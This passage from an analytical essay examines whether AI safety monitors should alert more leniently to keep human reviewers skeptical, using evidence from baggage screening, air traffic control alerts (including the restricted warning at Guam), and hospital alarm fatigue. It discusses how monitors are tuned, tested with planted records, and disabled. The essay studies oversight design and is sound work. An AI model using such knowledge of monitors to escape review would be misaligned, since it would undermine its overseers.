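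The informed group also trusted the monitor more, which counts against the idea that disclosing errors produces skepticism. According to the script printed in the paper, the experimenters told these participants that 24% (or 12%) of the trials would bring a false alarm. But those were the rates among images without a mine, which made up only half of the trials. The informed participants therefore expected twice as many false alarms as they got, which may explain some of their trust.

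Doubling the false alarms had no significant effect on trust in either group. But precision fell only from 87% to 79%, and participants received no feedback during these blocks, so they had to spot the false alarms themselves. An operator trying to make reviewers doubt alerts would probably lower precision much further.

The lenient threshold looks worse when compared with unaided work. In a second block without the monitor, after some practice, participants were right 84% of the time. Their d′ was significantly lower with the lenient monitor than in that block, but not with the stricter monitor. However, the two monitor blocks did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the threshold itself did any harm.

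### Other comparisons at equal sensitivity

The experiment in *On the relation between reliance and compliance*, discussed earlier for its results on trust, also lets us compare thresholds. Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3. Before each grid appeared, they saw a red cue if the monitor had classified it as containing a 3 and a green cue if it had not. Two of the four monitors had the same d′ of 1.93. The first monitor's red cues were right 75% of the time and its green cues 90% of the time, while the second's red cues were right 90% of the time and its green cues 75%. Since half of the grids contained a 3, the first monitor must have caught about 92% of the targets with a false-alarm rate of 31%, and the second about 69% with a false-alarm rate of 8%.

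The students' own d′ was much the same with either monitor. Once they had some experience, it averaged 1.41 without cues and 1.46 with them, so the monitors hardly helped. Someone who had just copied the cues would have scored 1.93. The other two monitors also had opposite biases, but their d′ was 3.03. With these, the students improved to between 2.1 and 2.3, again with no significant difference between the thresholds. The quality of the monitor mattered much more than its bias, although 15 people per group may have been too few to detect a small effect of bias.

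When only 75% of the red cues were right, false alarms reduced the students' reliance so much that they gave the green cues no measurable weight, even though 90% of those were right. Both colours were equally visible and every trial ended with feedback, so this can't be explained simply by false alarms being easier to notice than misses. Some of the doubt may have come from the monitor's d′, which was lower than in the comparison group, where 95% of the red cues were right. The skeptical students, who had stopped using a source of information more accurate than they were, judged the grids no better than those whose monitor missed more targets.

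Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, made a similar comparison using simulated baggage screening. Participants worked alone or with a monitor prone to either misses or false alarms, and a points system rewarded them for being strict, lenient or neutral. Participants with a strong reason to avoid misses showed no preference for a monitor that avoided them too. Neither accuracy nor response times showed that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses.

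Participants did report targets faster with the miss-prone monitor, as in the gauge experiment, regardless of what the points system rewarded. So doubt about alerts seems to slow people down fairly consistently, while its effect on accuracy varies.

These results may differ from those in the cockpit because a person searching images has no second task to neglect. AI oversight is more like the cockpit, since extra alerts compete for the reviewer's time. It also differs from both because reviewers often see only the flagged cases, so the threshold determines which cases they judge. A search experiment in which people see every image cannot measure that effect.

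### Screeners who dismissed false alerts but missed knives

Professionals might cope with false alarms better than students do. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed results from 99. The screeners examined 534 X-ray images of bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. A simulated monitor searched only for explosives and put a red frame around anything suspicious. In every group it flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alerts, so its alert precision was 60%.

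The groups differed in where the wrong alerts fell. For one group, all 32 were on harmless bags. For another, all 32 were on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, an error the researchers call a miscue. The third group had 16 of each. All three monitors had, in effect, the same threshold, but the result still matters for choosing a threshold, because a lower one produces more wrong alerts and some of these will fall on cases that contain a different problem.

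By most measures, these screeners were the kind of overseers the proposal is meant to produce. They rated their trust in the monitor at about 3 on a 1-to-7 scale. They accepted far fewer wrong alerts than right ones, and their own false-alarm rate did not exceed the monitor's 7%. They detected 90% to 93% of the bombs. Since the monitor flagged only 75%, the screeners must have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed, even if they accepted every correct alert.

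Even so, miscues lowered their detection of knives by about eight percentage points compared with the group whose wrong alerts were all on harmless bags. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to see, was less clear. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue leads people to stop searching, but response times did not differ between the groups, so there is no direct sign of a shorter search. The screeners recognised many of the miscues as wrong and could still overlook the knife, so doubting an alert does not ensure that a person searches the rest of the image.

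The effect at an airport would depend on how often miscues occur. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife bags had one. If the whole loss came from those bags, each miscue reduced the chance of finding the knife by about 16 percentage points. A monitor with a 7% false-alarm rate would put a miscue on roughly 7% of knife bags, lowering the average detection rate by about one point. At 20%, the top of the range that Huegli and colleagues give for current multi-view systems, the loss would be about three points.

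This estimate could be too low, because the mixed group had half as many miscues and did no better with knives. That may be partly because its wrong alerts were harder to interpret. In the group with only miscues, a wrong alert reliably indicated that the bag contained a gun or knife, and screeners could learn this from 66 practice images with feedback. In the mixed group, a wrong alert could mean either a harmless bag or a hidden weapon, as in real work. Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to do more harm where weapons are rarer than in the experiment.

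Huegli and colleagues recommend that the first screener no longer decide whether an alert is right. Every flagged bag would go to a second inspection, with a manual search or a test for traces of explosives, while the first screener would still look for other weapons. The decision to inspect a flagged bag would then not depend on the reviewer's skepticism. Staff can handle every flagged bag this way only if the threshold is strict enough or the monitor is good enough. The researchers think this is reasonable with newer scanners whose false-alarm rate is 5% or less.

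### Planted weapons

Many airports also use threat image projection (TIP), which gives screeners more weapons to find without changing a monitor. TIP inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or other weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted an item. If it had, the item disappears and the screener examines the image again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself. Airports typically use TIP on 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025).

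The main reason for TIP is that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and most screeners will hardly ever see a real bomb. Planted images make targets more common and give screeners feedback that they would otherwise almost never get. The images also measure performance, and under EU rules, a screener who detects too few of them has to take more training.

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. They compared these with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Those who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's hit rate on planted images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

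The average hit rate on planted images rose during the four years, but this does not show that TIP made screeners better. There was no comparison group without TIP, and the improvement could have come from experience, training, staff selection or familiarity with the pictures. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 pictures, and the airport replaced at least 10% of them a year, so a screener could see the same bomb more than once.

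Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. If screeners learn to look for these flaws, practice with planted images could make them worse at finding real weapons.

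That does not seem to be happening on a large scale. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers showed the images to 83 other screeners. Items lying at an odd angle to the rest of the contents were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that this flaw lowered the airport's miss rate only from 12.8% to 11.7%. The simplicity of the bags had a larger effect, since detection fell by about ten points when the researchers excluded the least cluttered images. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener who finds 88% of the planted items would probably find a smaller share of real ones.

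### Better detection or more willingness to report

A higher hit rate, even if proven, could mean that screeners had become better at recognising weapons or only that they had lowered their criterion. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two, because the TIP system counted real false alarms together with the many bags that screeners rejected for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. The link between performance on planted images and on covert tests is ambiguous in the same way, because a screener who reports anything slightly odd will tend to do well on both.

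A calculation shows how much a change of criterion could achieve by itself. Suppose a screener has a d′ of 3 and tries to make as few errors as possible, treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of bags that contain a weapon, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

When one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, c is 2.30, and the screener finds 21% of the weapons with a false-alarm rate of 0.007%. If planted items raise the share to 3%, c falls to 1.16, and the screener finds 63% of the weapons with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The screener's skill is the same in both cases. Missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so an airport should welcome the change even though it means four unnecessary searches in every 1,000 bags.

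Research on rare targets suggests that real people do respond in roughly this way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, describes work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for rare targets without feedback. Short blocks with frequent targets and feedback made them readier to report a target, and this persisted when targets became rare again. In another experiment, Schwark and colleagues gave people false feedback, telling them that they had missed targets in some images that were empty. This also led people to report targets more often and to detect more of the rare ones. The images themselves had not changed, so expecting more targets was enough to produce the effect, though few operators would want to rely on lying to their staff.

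Evidence for a gain in skill is weaker. In laboratory vigilance tasks, artificial signals have increased the detection of real ones when the two looked alike, but the increase can again come from a lower criterion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted cases) did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case. Double screening is a demanding standard, so planted cases may still be useful, but the result suggests comparing their cost with that of a second reader.

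A field trial of TIP could have settled much of this. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) set one out for the US Federal Aviation Administration, with sites in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, to find out whether TIP improved and maintained screeners' detection of bombs. The CTX 5000 scanner flagged possible explosives for a screener to judge, so the trial would have covered almost the same situation as a person reviewing an AI monitor's alerts. Yet in 2022 Riz à Porta and colleagues still based the case for TIP mainly on research about rare targets, feedback and motivation, rather than on a comparison of screeners with and without it.

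### Planted items compared with a lower threshold

Planting items and lowering the threshold both give reviewers more harmful records to practise on, but planting raises the share of alerts that are harmful, while lowering the threshold reduces it. In the earlier example of AI agents, the strict threshold produced about 560 alerts, of which 60 were real. If the operator adds 60 planted records of harmful actions, each with an alert attached, the harmful share rises from 10.7% to 19%, and reviewing the planted records takes two hours at two minutes each. Moving to the lenient threshold instead adds only 28 harmful actions, along with about 4,500 false alarms and 150 hours of work, and the harmful share falls to 1.7%.

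The two changes should therefore push a reviewer's criterion in opposite directions. A reviewer has more reason to expect and report harm when harmful records are planted, and more reason to dismiss flagged records after thousands of extra false alarms. If the worry is that reviewers dismiss real problems, planting addresses it and a lower threshold may make it worse.

An operator might instead worry that reviewers confirm whatever the monitor flags. Planted harmful records would then reward that habit. The operator should plant harmless records with alerts attached, and immediately tell any reviewer who confirms one about the mistake. These are deliberate false alarms, but the operator chooses how many to plant and knows the answer to each. Some baggage systems already insert complete images of harmless bags, as Buser and colleagues note, and can measure false alarms as well as hits. With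 planted records of both kinds, an AI operator could calculate each reviewer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) and see which measure showed the problem.

Planting harmful records can also replace the version of the proposal that tunes the monitor to miss more. At the strict threshold, a spot check of 500 unflagged actions would usually find nothing harmful. Planting at the 2.9% rate used at the airport in Buser's study would put about 15 harmful records in that sample. This would give the reviewer a reason to keep looking without making the monitor miss more.

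None of this catches a harmful action that the monitor fails to flag, unless a more watchful reviewer happens to sample it. If misses do enough harm, that is still a good reason to lower the monitor's threshold, whether or not doing so keeps reviewers skeptical.

Telling screeners whether an item was planted may also lead them to treat the bag as dealt with. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once they learn that nothing was planted in it. This is one of their reasons for keeping covert tests, in which the object is real and no message reveals it.

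Measuring individual reviewers also takes many planted items. At the airport in Buser's study, reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups, took between 93 and 189 images per screener in half a year. For decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324. The 60 planted records in the example would be too few to meet either standard even if one person reviewed them all.

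## Air traffic control: false alerts in daily work and a warning switched off at Guam

Air traffic controllers use their monitors for years, whereas participants in laboratory experiments use one for a few hours at most. Controllers also get many alerts that need no action, so their records are a good place to look for a cry-wolf effect in real work. Radar data from five US control centres show no sign of one. At Guam, however, staff had restricted a warning because it raised too many false alarms, and in 1997 an airliner hit a hill in the area where they had silenced it.

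### What the controller knows and the computer doesn't

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to lose separation, meaning they will be closer together than the rules allow. The computer projects each aircraft's path a short time ahead and raises an alert if the projected distance between them falls below the minimum. The minimum safe altitude warning does much the same for an aircraft and the terrain or buildings beneath it.

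In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) explain that both alerts follow the usual fail-safe rule of setting a low threshold to avoid misses. Nobody chose the low threshold to keep controllers skeptical.

The alerts also have a time threshold. If the computer predicts further ahead, the controller has longer to act, but the prediction is based on less information. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the example of two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions. The computer raises an alert because it lacks the information that one of them will turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. The controller may well know about the turn, and can then dismiss the alert at a glance. Many false alarms in air traffic control are probably easier to judge than those in the gauge experiment.

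### Five centres with different rates of false alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records around 495 conflict alerts at five US en route centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports. About 45% of the alerts were false. The researchers treated a change in an aircraft's path as the controller's response. They found that controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or take longer to act on them. These centres did not have more losses of separation either, according to a conference paper on the same research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009).

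About 55% of the alerts were true, almost the same share as for the false-alarm-prone monitor in the gauge experiment, whose users took four times as long to respond to a true alert as users of a perfect monitor. The results probably differed because controllers watch the traffic themselves. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, and a controller who is already dealing with a conflict doesn't have to decide whether to believe an alert about it.

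This explanation also makes the result less reassuring, because an alert is most valuable when the controller has overlooked the conflict. If many of the responses came from controllers who had already seen the problem, the speed of those responses is weak evidence of how controllers would treat an alert about a conflict they had missed. Radar records show when an aircraft turned, but not what the controller had noticed beforehand.

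The comparison is also a weak test of how false alarms affect controllers. With only five centres, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the comparison could have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect. Nobody assigned controllers to centres at random or changed an alert threshold to measure the effect. The centres' rates of false alerts may have differed because of their traffic, which could also affect how easily controllers spot a conflict. And if controllers at all five had learned long ago to discount the alerts, comparing the centres would not reveal it.

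Even taken at face value, the result gives little support to tuning for skepticism. The finding is only that controllers did no worse where more alerts were false, and tuning for skepticism would be supported only if they did better. They also look ahead as an ordinary part of the job, and would presumably keep doing so if the alerts were perfect.

### How many alerts controllers could do without

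Allendoerfer and colleagues, working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), measured the broader category of nuisance alerts. An alert can be correct and still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem. The researchers listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it, and counted as a response any message that addressed the situation. Their sample came from 5 en route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic around airports.

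| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, terminal | Altitude warnings, en route | Altitude warnings, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response from the controller | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Estimated upper limit for nuisance or unnecessary alerts | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

The upper limits appear to add the alerts that came too late to be useful. When controllers responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. For en route conflict alerts, 62% received no response, and 67% of the other 38% is about 25%, which brings the total to 87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper, gave only the lower figures, from 44% to 91%, as its estimate of unnecessary alerts. The lower figures are easier to defend, since a controller may be glad of an alert that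 confirms a decision. Both sets of figures probably overstate the problem for an average shift, because the researchers mostly chose the places and hours with the most alerts.

Of the aircraft involved in en route conflict alerts, 52% were military aircraft, training flights, helicopters or others that often fly under special arrangements made in advance. For en route altitude warnings, the share was 85%. Controllers are often right to do nothing about alerts involving these aircraft, so a low response rate is poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

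Slow responses are just as ambiguous. When a controller's first response to a conflict alert was an instruction given after the alert appeared, the median delay was about 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed before changing any aircraft's course, though the delay could also look like distrust. In the few cases where a controller's first response to an altitude warning was to tell someone about it, they did so within about five seconds.

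None of the 2,053 alerts in the wider sample, which included those without usable recordings, led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft safely separated. But finding none in a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 700. The 22 facilities had logged more than 48,000 alerts in about a week, even though the en route centres supplied only their two busiest hours of each day. At that rate, those alerts would have led to about 70 operational errors.

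The FAA commissioned the study because controllers had apparently failed to respond properly to alerts before a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had also pointed to 11 investigations since 2002 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that too many nuisance alerts may have contributed, but they did not measure the effect on controllers' performance and instead rely on research from other settings, including hospitals.

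They also apply the cockpit researchers' minimum of 70% reliability for a useful monitor. They argue that because more than 80% of alerts are unnecessary, the system would have to improve dramatically before one could conclude that it significantly helps controllers. But these percentages measure different things. In the gauge experiment, reliability also counted the trials when the monitor correctly stayed silent. A conflict alert system is correctly silent nearly all the time, so its reliability by that measure could be very high even if most of its alerts were unnecessary.

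### Two true alerts in 315

The most extreme record comes from West Africa. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports on 315 conflict alerts in the region's upper airspace over 11 months. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and found that 313 were false. The alert precision was therefore 0.6%, lower than the 1.7% of the lenient AI monitor in the earlier example.

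A higher threshold would have done little to prevent most of these false alerts. In 258 cases, the computer failed to combine an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, so it created a duplicate track and warned that the two would collide. Most of the other false alerts arose when controllers closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before the aircraft left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload. Better software and a change in controllers' habits would remove such alerts without making the monitor miss anything.

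The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said they reduced their awareness of the traffic. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while the other seven simply inhibited it to stop it. Most therefore claimed to check alerts that were almost never true, though people may describe their own habits generously. There were no incidents in the period, but the controllers had other, more accurate alerts that warned of conflicts earlier. There were only two true alerts, too few to show whether controllers would have responded to a real emergency.

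### The ring around Guam

Individual controllers can suppress one alert at a time, but at Guam a software setting suppressed almost all altitude warnings for everyone. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared the setting in March 1993 to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. It restricted the minimum safe altitude warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar antenna. The ring made up less than 4% of the area within 55 miles, and the airport and its approaches lay well inside it.

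The setting took effect in February 1995. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed to use it until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement. In July 1995, evaluators reported that the warning was operating but inhibited. The following year, the facility installed new software with the same setting.

The formal safeguards did not catch the problem. The FAA (1997) told investigators that turning the warning off would have required a waiver, and that it had granted none. The ring had nearly the same effect without a waiver. Technicians checked every week that the alarm made a sound, and every month they tested the system with a simulated aircraft at a position and altitude that should trigger a warning. A simulated aircraft in the ring would have triggered a warning. By the time of the investigation, the facility had new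 managers, and the FAA could find no correspondence explaining the setting.

### Korean Air flight 801

On the night of August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul approached Guam in rain. The glideslope, a radio signal that guides an aircraft down at the correct angle, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and stay above a minimum altitude at each step. The captain descended too early, and the aircraft hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board.

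The NTSB's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), gives the crew's errors as the probable cause. The captain did not adequately brief or carry out the approach, and the first officer and flight engineer did not effectively monitor him. His fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The board also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by deliberately inhibiting the altitude warning and managing the system poorly.

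The NTSB found that if the warning had worked as originally intended, the radar controller would have seen and heard it about 64 seconds before the crash. The NTSB judged that this would have been enough time for him to tell the airport tower, the tower to tell the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill.

Even with enough time to act, people might not have used it. The crew had a separate warning system in the cockpit and, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), failed to react to several of its callouts. When it warned that the aircraft was descending too fast, the first officer answered "sink rate okay". About 12 seconds before impact, it announced that they had reached their minimum height. If the captain had started to climb then, the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet, but the climb did not begin until about eight seconds later.

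The radar controller had also stopped watching the flight after handing it over to the tower, although the rules required him to continue. Another of his displays had its own altitude warning, which showed an alert starting about six seconds before the crash, and he seems not to have noticed it. That alert may have been silent, since the FAA told investigators that having no audible alarm on en route displays was accepted practice. The warning that staff had restricted would have been audible and would have come much earlier. A message from the tower might also have been harder for the crew to dismiss than another automated callout. For these reasons the board's finding is plausible, although nobody can know whether each person would have acted in time.

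The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash. Even with adjusted settings, it raised about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, controllers would have had about 16,000 during the two and a half years the ring was in use. That burden is real and helps explain why staff at Guam wanted to be rid of the alarms, but it is small compared with a reasonable chance of preventing one such crash.

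### When an organisation stops listening

People also silenced the warning at facilities other than Guam. After the crash, the FAA interviewed staff at ten facilities about how they used it. According to Dunham's summary for the safety board, *NTSB Staff Review and Conclusions*, nearly everyone described nuisance alarms as chronic, and controllers tended to "tune out" the horn. One remarked, "Visitors hear the alarm more than we do." Palm Springs routinely inhibited part of its coverage on clear days because surrounding terrain set off so many false alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention a facility where someone had muted the speaker with paper and masking tape. News On 6's *Low-level radar system faulted in fatal crashes* reported that controllers had also put cardboard over speakers, and that the FAA had been warned after a 1994 crash near Washington about problems with the system.

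The comments about tuning out the horn are some evidence of a cry-wolf effect, which the radar study did not find. But they concern a different alert, and people can stop noticing a sound while still responding to the display. Even if controllers respond to every alert they receive, false alarms can lead their organisation to disable an alert altogether. A study of individual response times would not detect that harm.

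Disabling a monitor also makes it harder for reviewers to judge what its silence means. At the ten facilities, operational staff generally did not know where the inhibited areas were or how to find out. A controller who assumes the warning is on will rely on its silence, even though it stays silent in an inhibited area whatever the danger. During inspections after the crash, the FAA found a previously unknown inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina.

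Lowering an AI monitor's threshold to keep reviewers skeptical creates more alerts, which gives managers more reason to switch the monitor off. In the earlier example, the lenient monitor produces about nine times as many alerts as the strict one. It flags 88 harmful actions, while the strict one flags 60. But if managers tired of false alarms kept the lenient monitor off more than about 32% of the time, it would flag fewer harmful actions than a strict monitor that they left on.

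One response is to forbid people to suppress alerts, and the NTSB has recommended shrinking the areas without altitude warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that where most alerts are nuisances, leaving them all on may be the greater risk. They propose suppression that works like an alarm clock's snooze button. For two aircraft landing on parallel runways, the system might hold back an alert when the projected loss of separation is 75 seconds away, but raise it if that falls to 25 seconds. At Guam, by contrast, the warning stayed off no matter how low an aircraft flew, and the setting had no expiry date.

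## Hospital alarms: response times after many unneeded alerts

Air traffic controllers watch the traffic whether or not an alert sounds, which may be why the radar study found no cry-wolf effect among them. A nurse outside a patient's room often has little information besides the alarm. Hospital monitors track heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. Most of these alarms need no action. When staff respond slowly or not at all, and hospitals attribute this to hearing too many alarms, they call it alarm fatigue.

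In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms. But Bonafide and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that there was little evidence from hospitals that alarm fatigue existed. They filmed nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to look for it.

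### Timing nurses on video

The researchers filmed 36 nurses in 40 sessions totaling 210 hours. Half of the sessions were with children in intensive care for heart or lung failure, and half were on a general ward. The researchers timed only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They measured response time from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. Most alarms also sent the nurse a text message that gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

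Only 12.9% of the intensive-care alarms and 1.0% of the ward alarms were actionable, meaning they led, or should have led, to an intervention or a bedside consultation. These figures are close to the alert precision of the strict and lenient AI monitors in the earlier example (10.7% and 1.7%). The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. The difference in precision may not be the reason, because intensive-care nurses also had sicker patients and fewer of them.

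A better comparison is within each unit. For each alarm, Bonafide and colleagues counted how many alarms needing no action the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

| Unneeded alarms in the previous two hours | 0–29 | 30–79 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: alarms timed | 70 | 122 | 27 |
| Intensive care: observed median response | 1.6 min | 6.3 min | 16.0 min |
| Intensive care: modeled response | 2.8 min | 5.3 min | 8.5 min |
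| Ward: alarms timed | 159 | 211 | 58 |
| Ward: observed median response | 9.8 min | 11.6 min | 8.3 min |
| Ward: time taken to answer 75% of alarms | 17.8 min | 22.4 min | 57.6 min |
| Ward: modeled response | 7.7 min | 11.5 min | 15.6 min |

The modeled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In both units, response times in the two busier groups differed significantly from those in the quietest group, but not from each other.

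The observed times on the ward show that after 80 or more unneeded alarms, nurses answered half of the next ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest unneeded alarms. But a quarter went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. Nurses seem to have gone to some alarms as usual and left others alone. The category of 80 or more was meant to capture the 5% of patients with the most alarms, and the ward group had only 20 patients, so the long waits may come from one or two children.

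The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. At 80 alarms in two hours, or one every 90 seconds, a nurse who checked each one would have time for nothing else, however much they trusted the monitor. The nurse may also know that a particular child's alarms are harmless, perhaps because the child keeps disturbing the sensor by moving. The researchers counted only alarms from the same child, so they could not separate this kind of knowledge from a general weariness with alarms. Slow responses might also cause some of the alarms, since a loose sensor keeps setting them off until somebody fixes it.

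### A larger study without the effect

Bonafide and colleagues followed this with a larger study on one unit of the same hospital, published in 2017. It covered 100 children and 38 nurses over 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the children's monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, or about one in 235. This time the researchers had enough data to adjust for other factors, and the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. Other things did:

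| Faster responses | Slower responses |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 min | Other alarms: 10.4 min |
| Nurse with one patient: 3.5 min | Nurse with more patients: 10.6 min |
| Nurse with under a year's experience: 4.4 min | Nurse with more experience: 8.8 min |
| Child under the complex care service: 5.3 min | Other children: 11.1 min |
| Child with an earlier alarm that needed intervention: 5.5 min | Child without one: 10.7 min |
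| No family at the bedside: 6.3 min | Family present: 11.7 min |

Most of these differences make sense if nurses estimate how likely an alarm is to be serious and whether anyone else would notice. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses do this by intuition and rules of thumb. If so, the number of recent false alarms matters less than what the nurse knows about the child and the type of alarm.

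The effect of an earlier alarm that needed intervention is relevant to the planted weapons in baggage screening. The 2015 paper had predicted this effect, on the grounds that a nurse who has just had to rescue a child will take that child's next alarm more seriously. But a child who has needed one intervention is also more likely to need another, so nurses may have been responding to the child's illness rather than to the recent true alarm.

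Ordinary tiredness also seems to slow nurses' responses. In *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, Livernois reports that response times rose by 15% with every hour of a nurse's shift. If the increases compound, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start. Based on the hospital data, an operator considering lowering an AI monitor's threshold has more reason to worry about the added workload than about false alarms in the previous two hours.

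The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to unneeded alarms may contribute more to alarm fatigue than short-term exposure. The filmed children set off about 21 alarms an hour each, and at a similar rate a nurse would hear tens of thousands in a year. The slower responses of more experienced nurses fit this explanation, but they could also mean that experienced nurses have learned which alarms can wait, while new nurses hurry to them all. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether experienced nurses were also slower to answer the alarms that mattered.

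Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average, and suggests that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would be important. These nurses doubted most alerts but still responded quickly to the actionable ones, so they come closer than anyone in the cockpit experiments to the reviewers the proposal is meant to produce.

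That figure is based on at most 50 alarms, however, and on fewer if a nurse was already in the room for some of them. The way researchers classify alarms may also make the nurses look more skilled than they were. Under the 2015 definition, an alarm is actionable if it leads to an intervention. If a nurse arrives late and the child has recovered unaided, the same alarm may count as non-actionable. Even if the nurses were as skilled as they seem, the study gives no evidence that false alarms made them so.

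### Newborns whose alarms stop by themselves

A Dutch study supports the view that nurses' responses depend more on the patient's condition than on the number of alarms. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten infants in newborn intensive care for about 2,400 hours. When a critical alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds 26% of the time. Nurses responded faster to infants whose condition was unstable and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses.

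The number of alarms was a poor predictor of how often nurses responded promptly. A nurse came within 90 seconds for 12% of the 1,573 alarms from the infant with the most, and for 8% of the 75 alarms from the infant with the fewest. An infant with a bloodstream infection got a prompt response to 20% of 517 alarms. The sample of ten infants is too small to rule out an effect of alarm numbers, but the illness seems to have mattered more.

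Ignoring an alarm for a few seconds was often reasonable. Half of the alarms for low oxygen ended within 10 seconds, before most nurses could have reached the room, and nurses were more likely to respond the longer an alarm lasted. In a survey of 56 nurses on the unit, most considered critical alarms relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. Nurses looked at their handheld devices first and used what they knew about the infant. A reviewer of AI actions usually can't wait for a problem to resolve itself, because waiting won't undo harm such as a leaked file.

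### False alarms and useless ones

Like the nuisance alerts in air traffic control, a hospital alarm can be correct and still unneeded. Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" for this reason. They called an alarm valid if it correctly described the patient's physical state, whether or not anyone needed to act. Their 2015 figures divide as follows:

| | Intensive care | Ward |
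|---|---|---|
| Invalid (a sensor fault or movement, for example) | 24.4% | 61.1% |
| Valid, but no action needed | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Actionable | 12.9% | 1.0% |

Heart-rate alarms in intensive care are an extreme case. About 95% were valid but 1% were actionable, so a more accurate sensor would hardly have helped.

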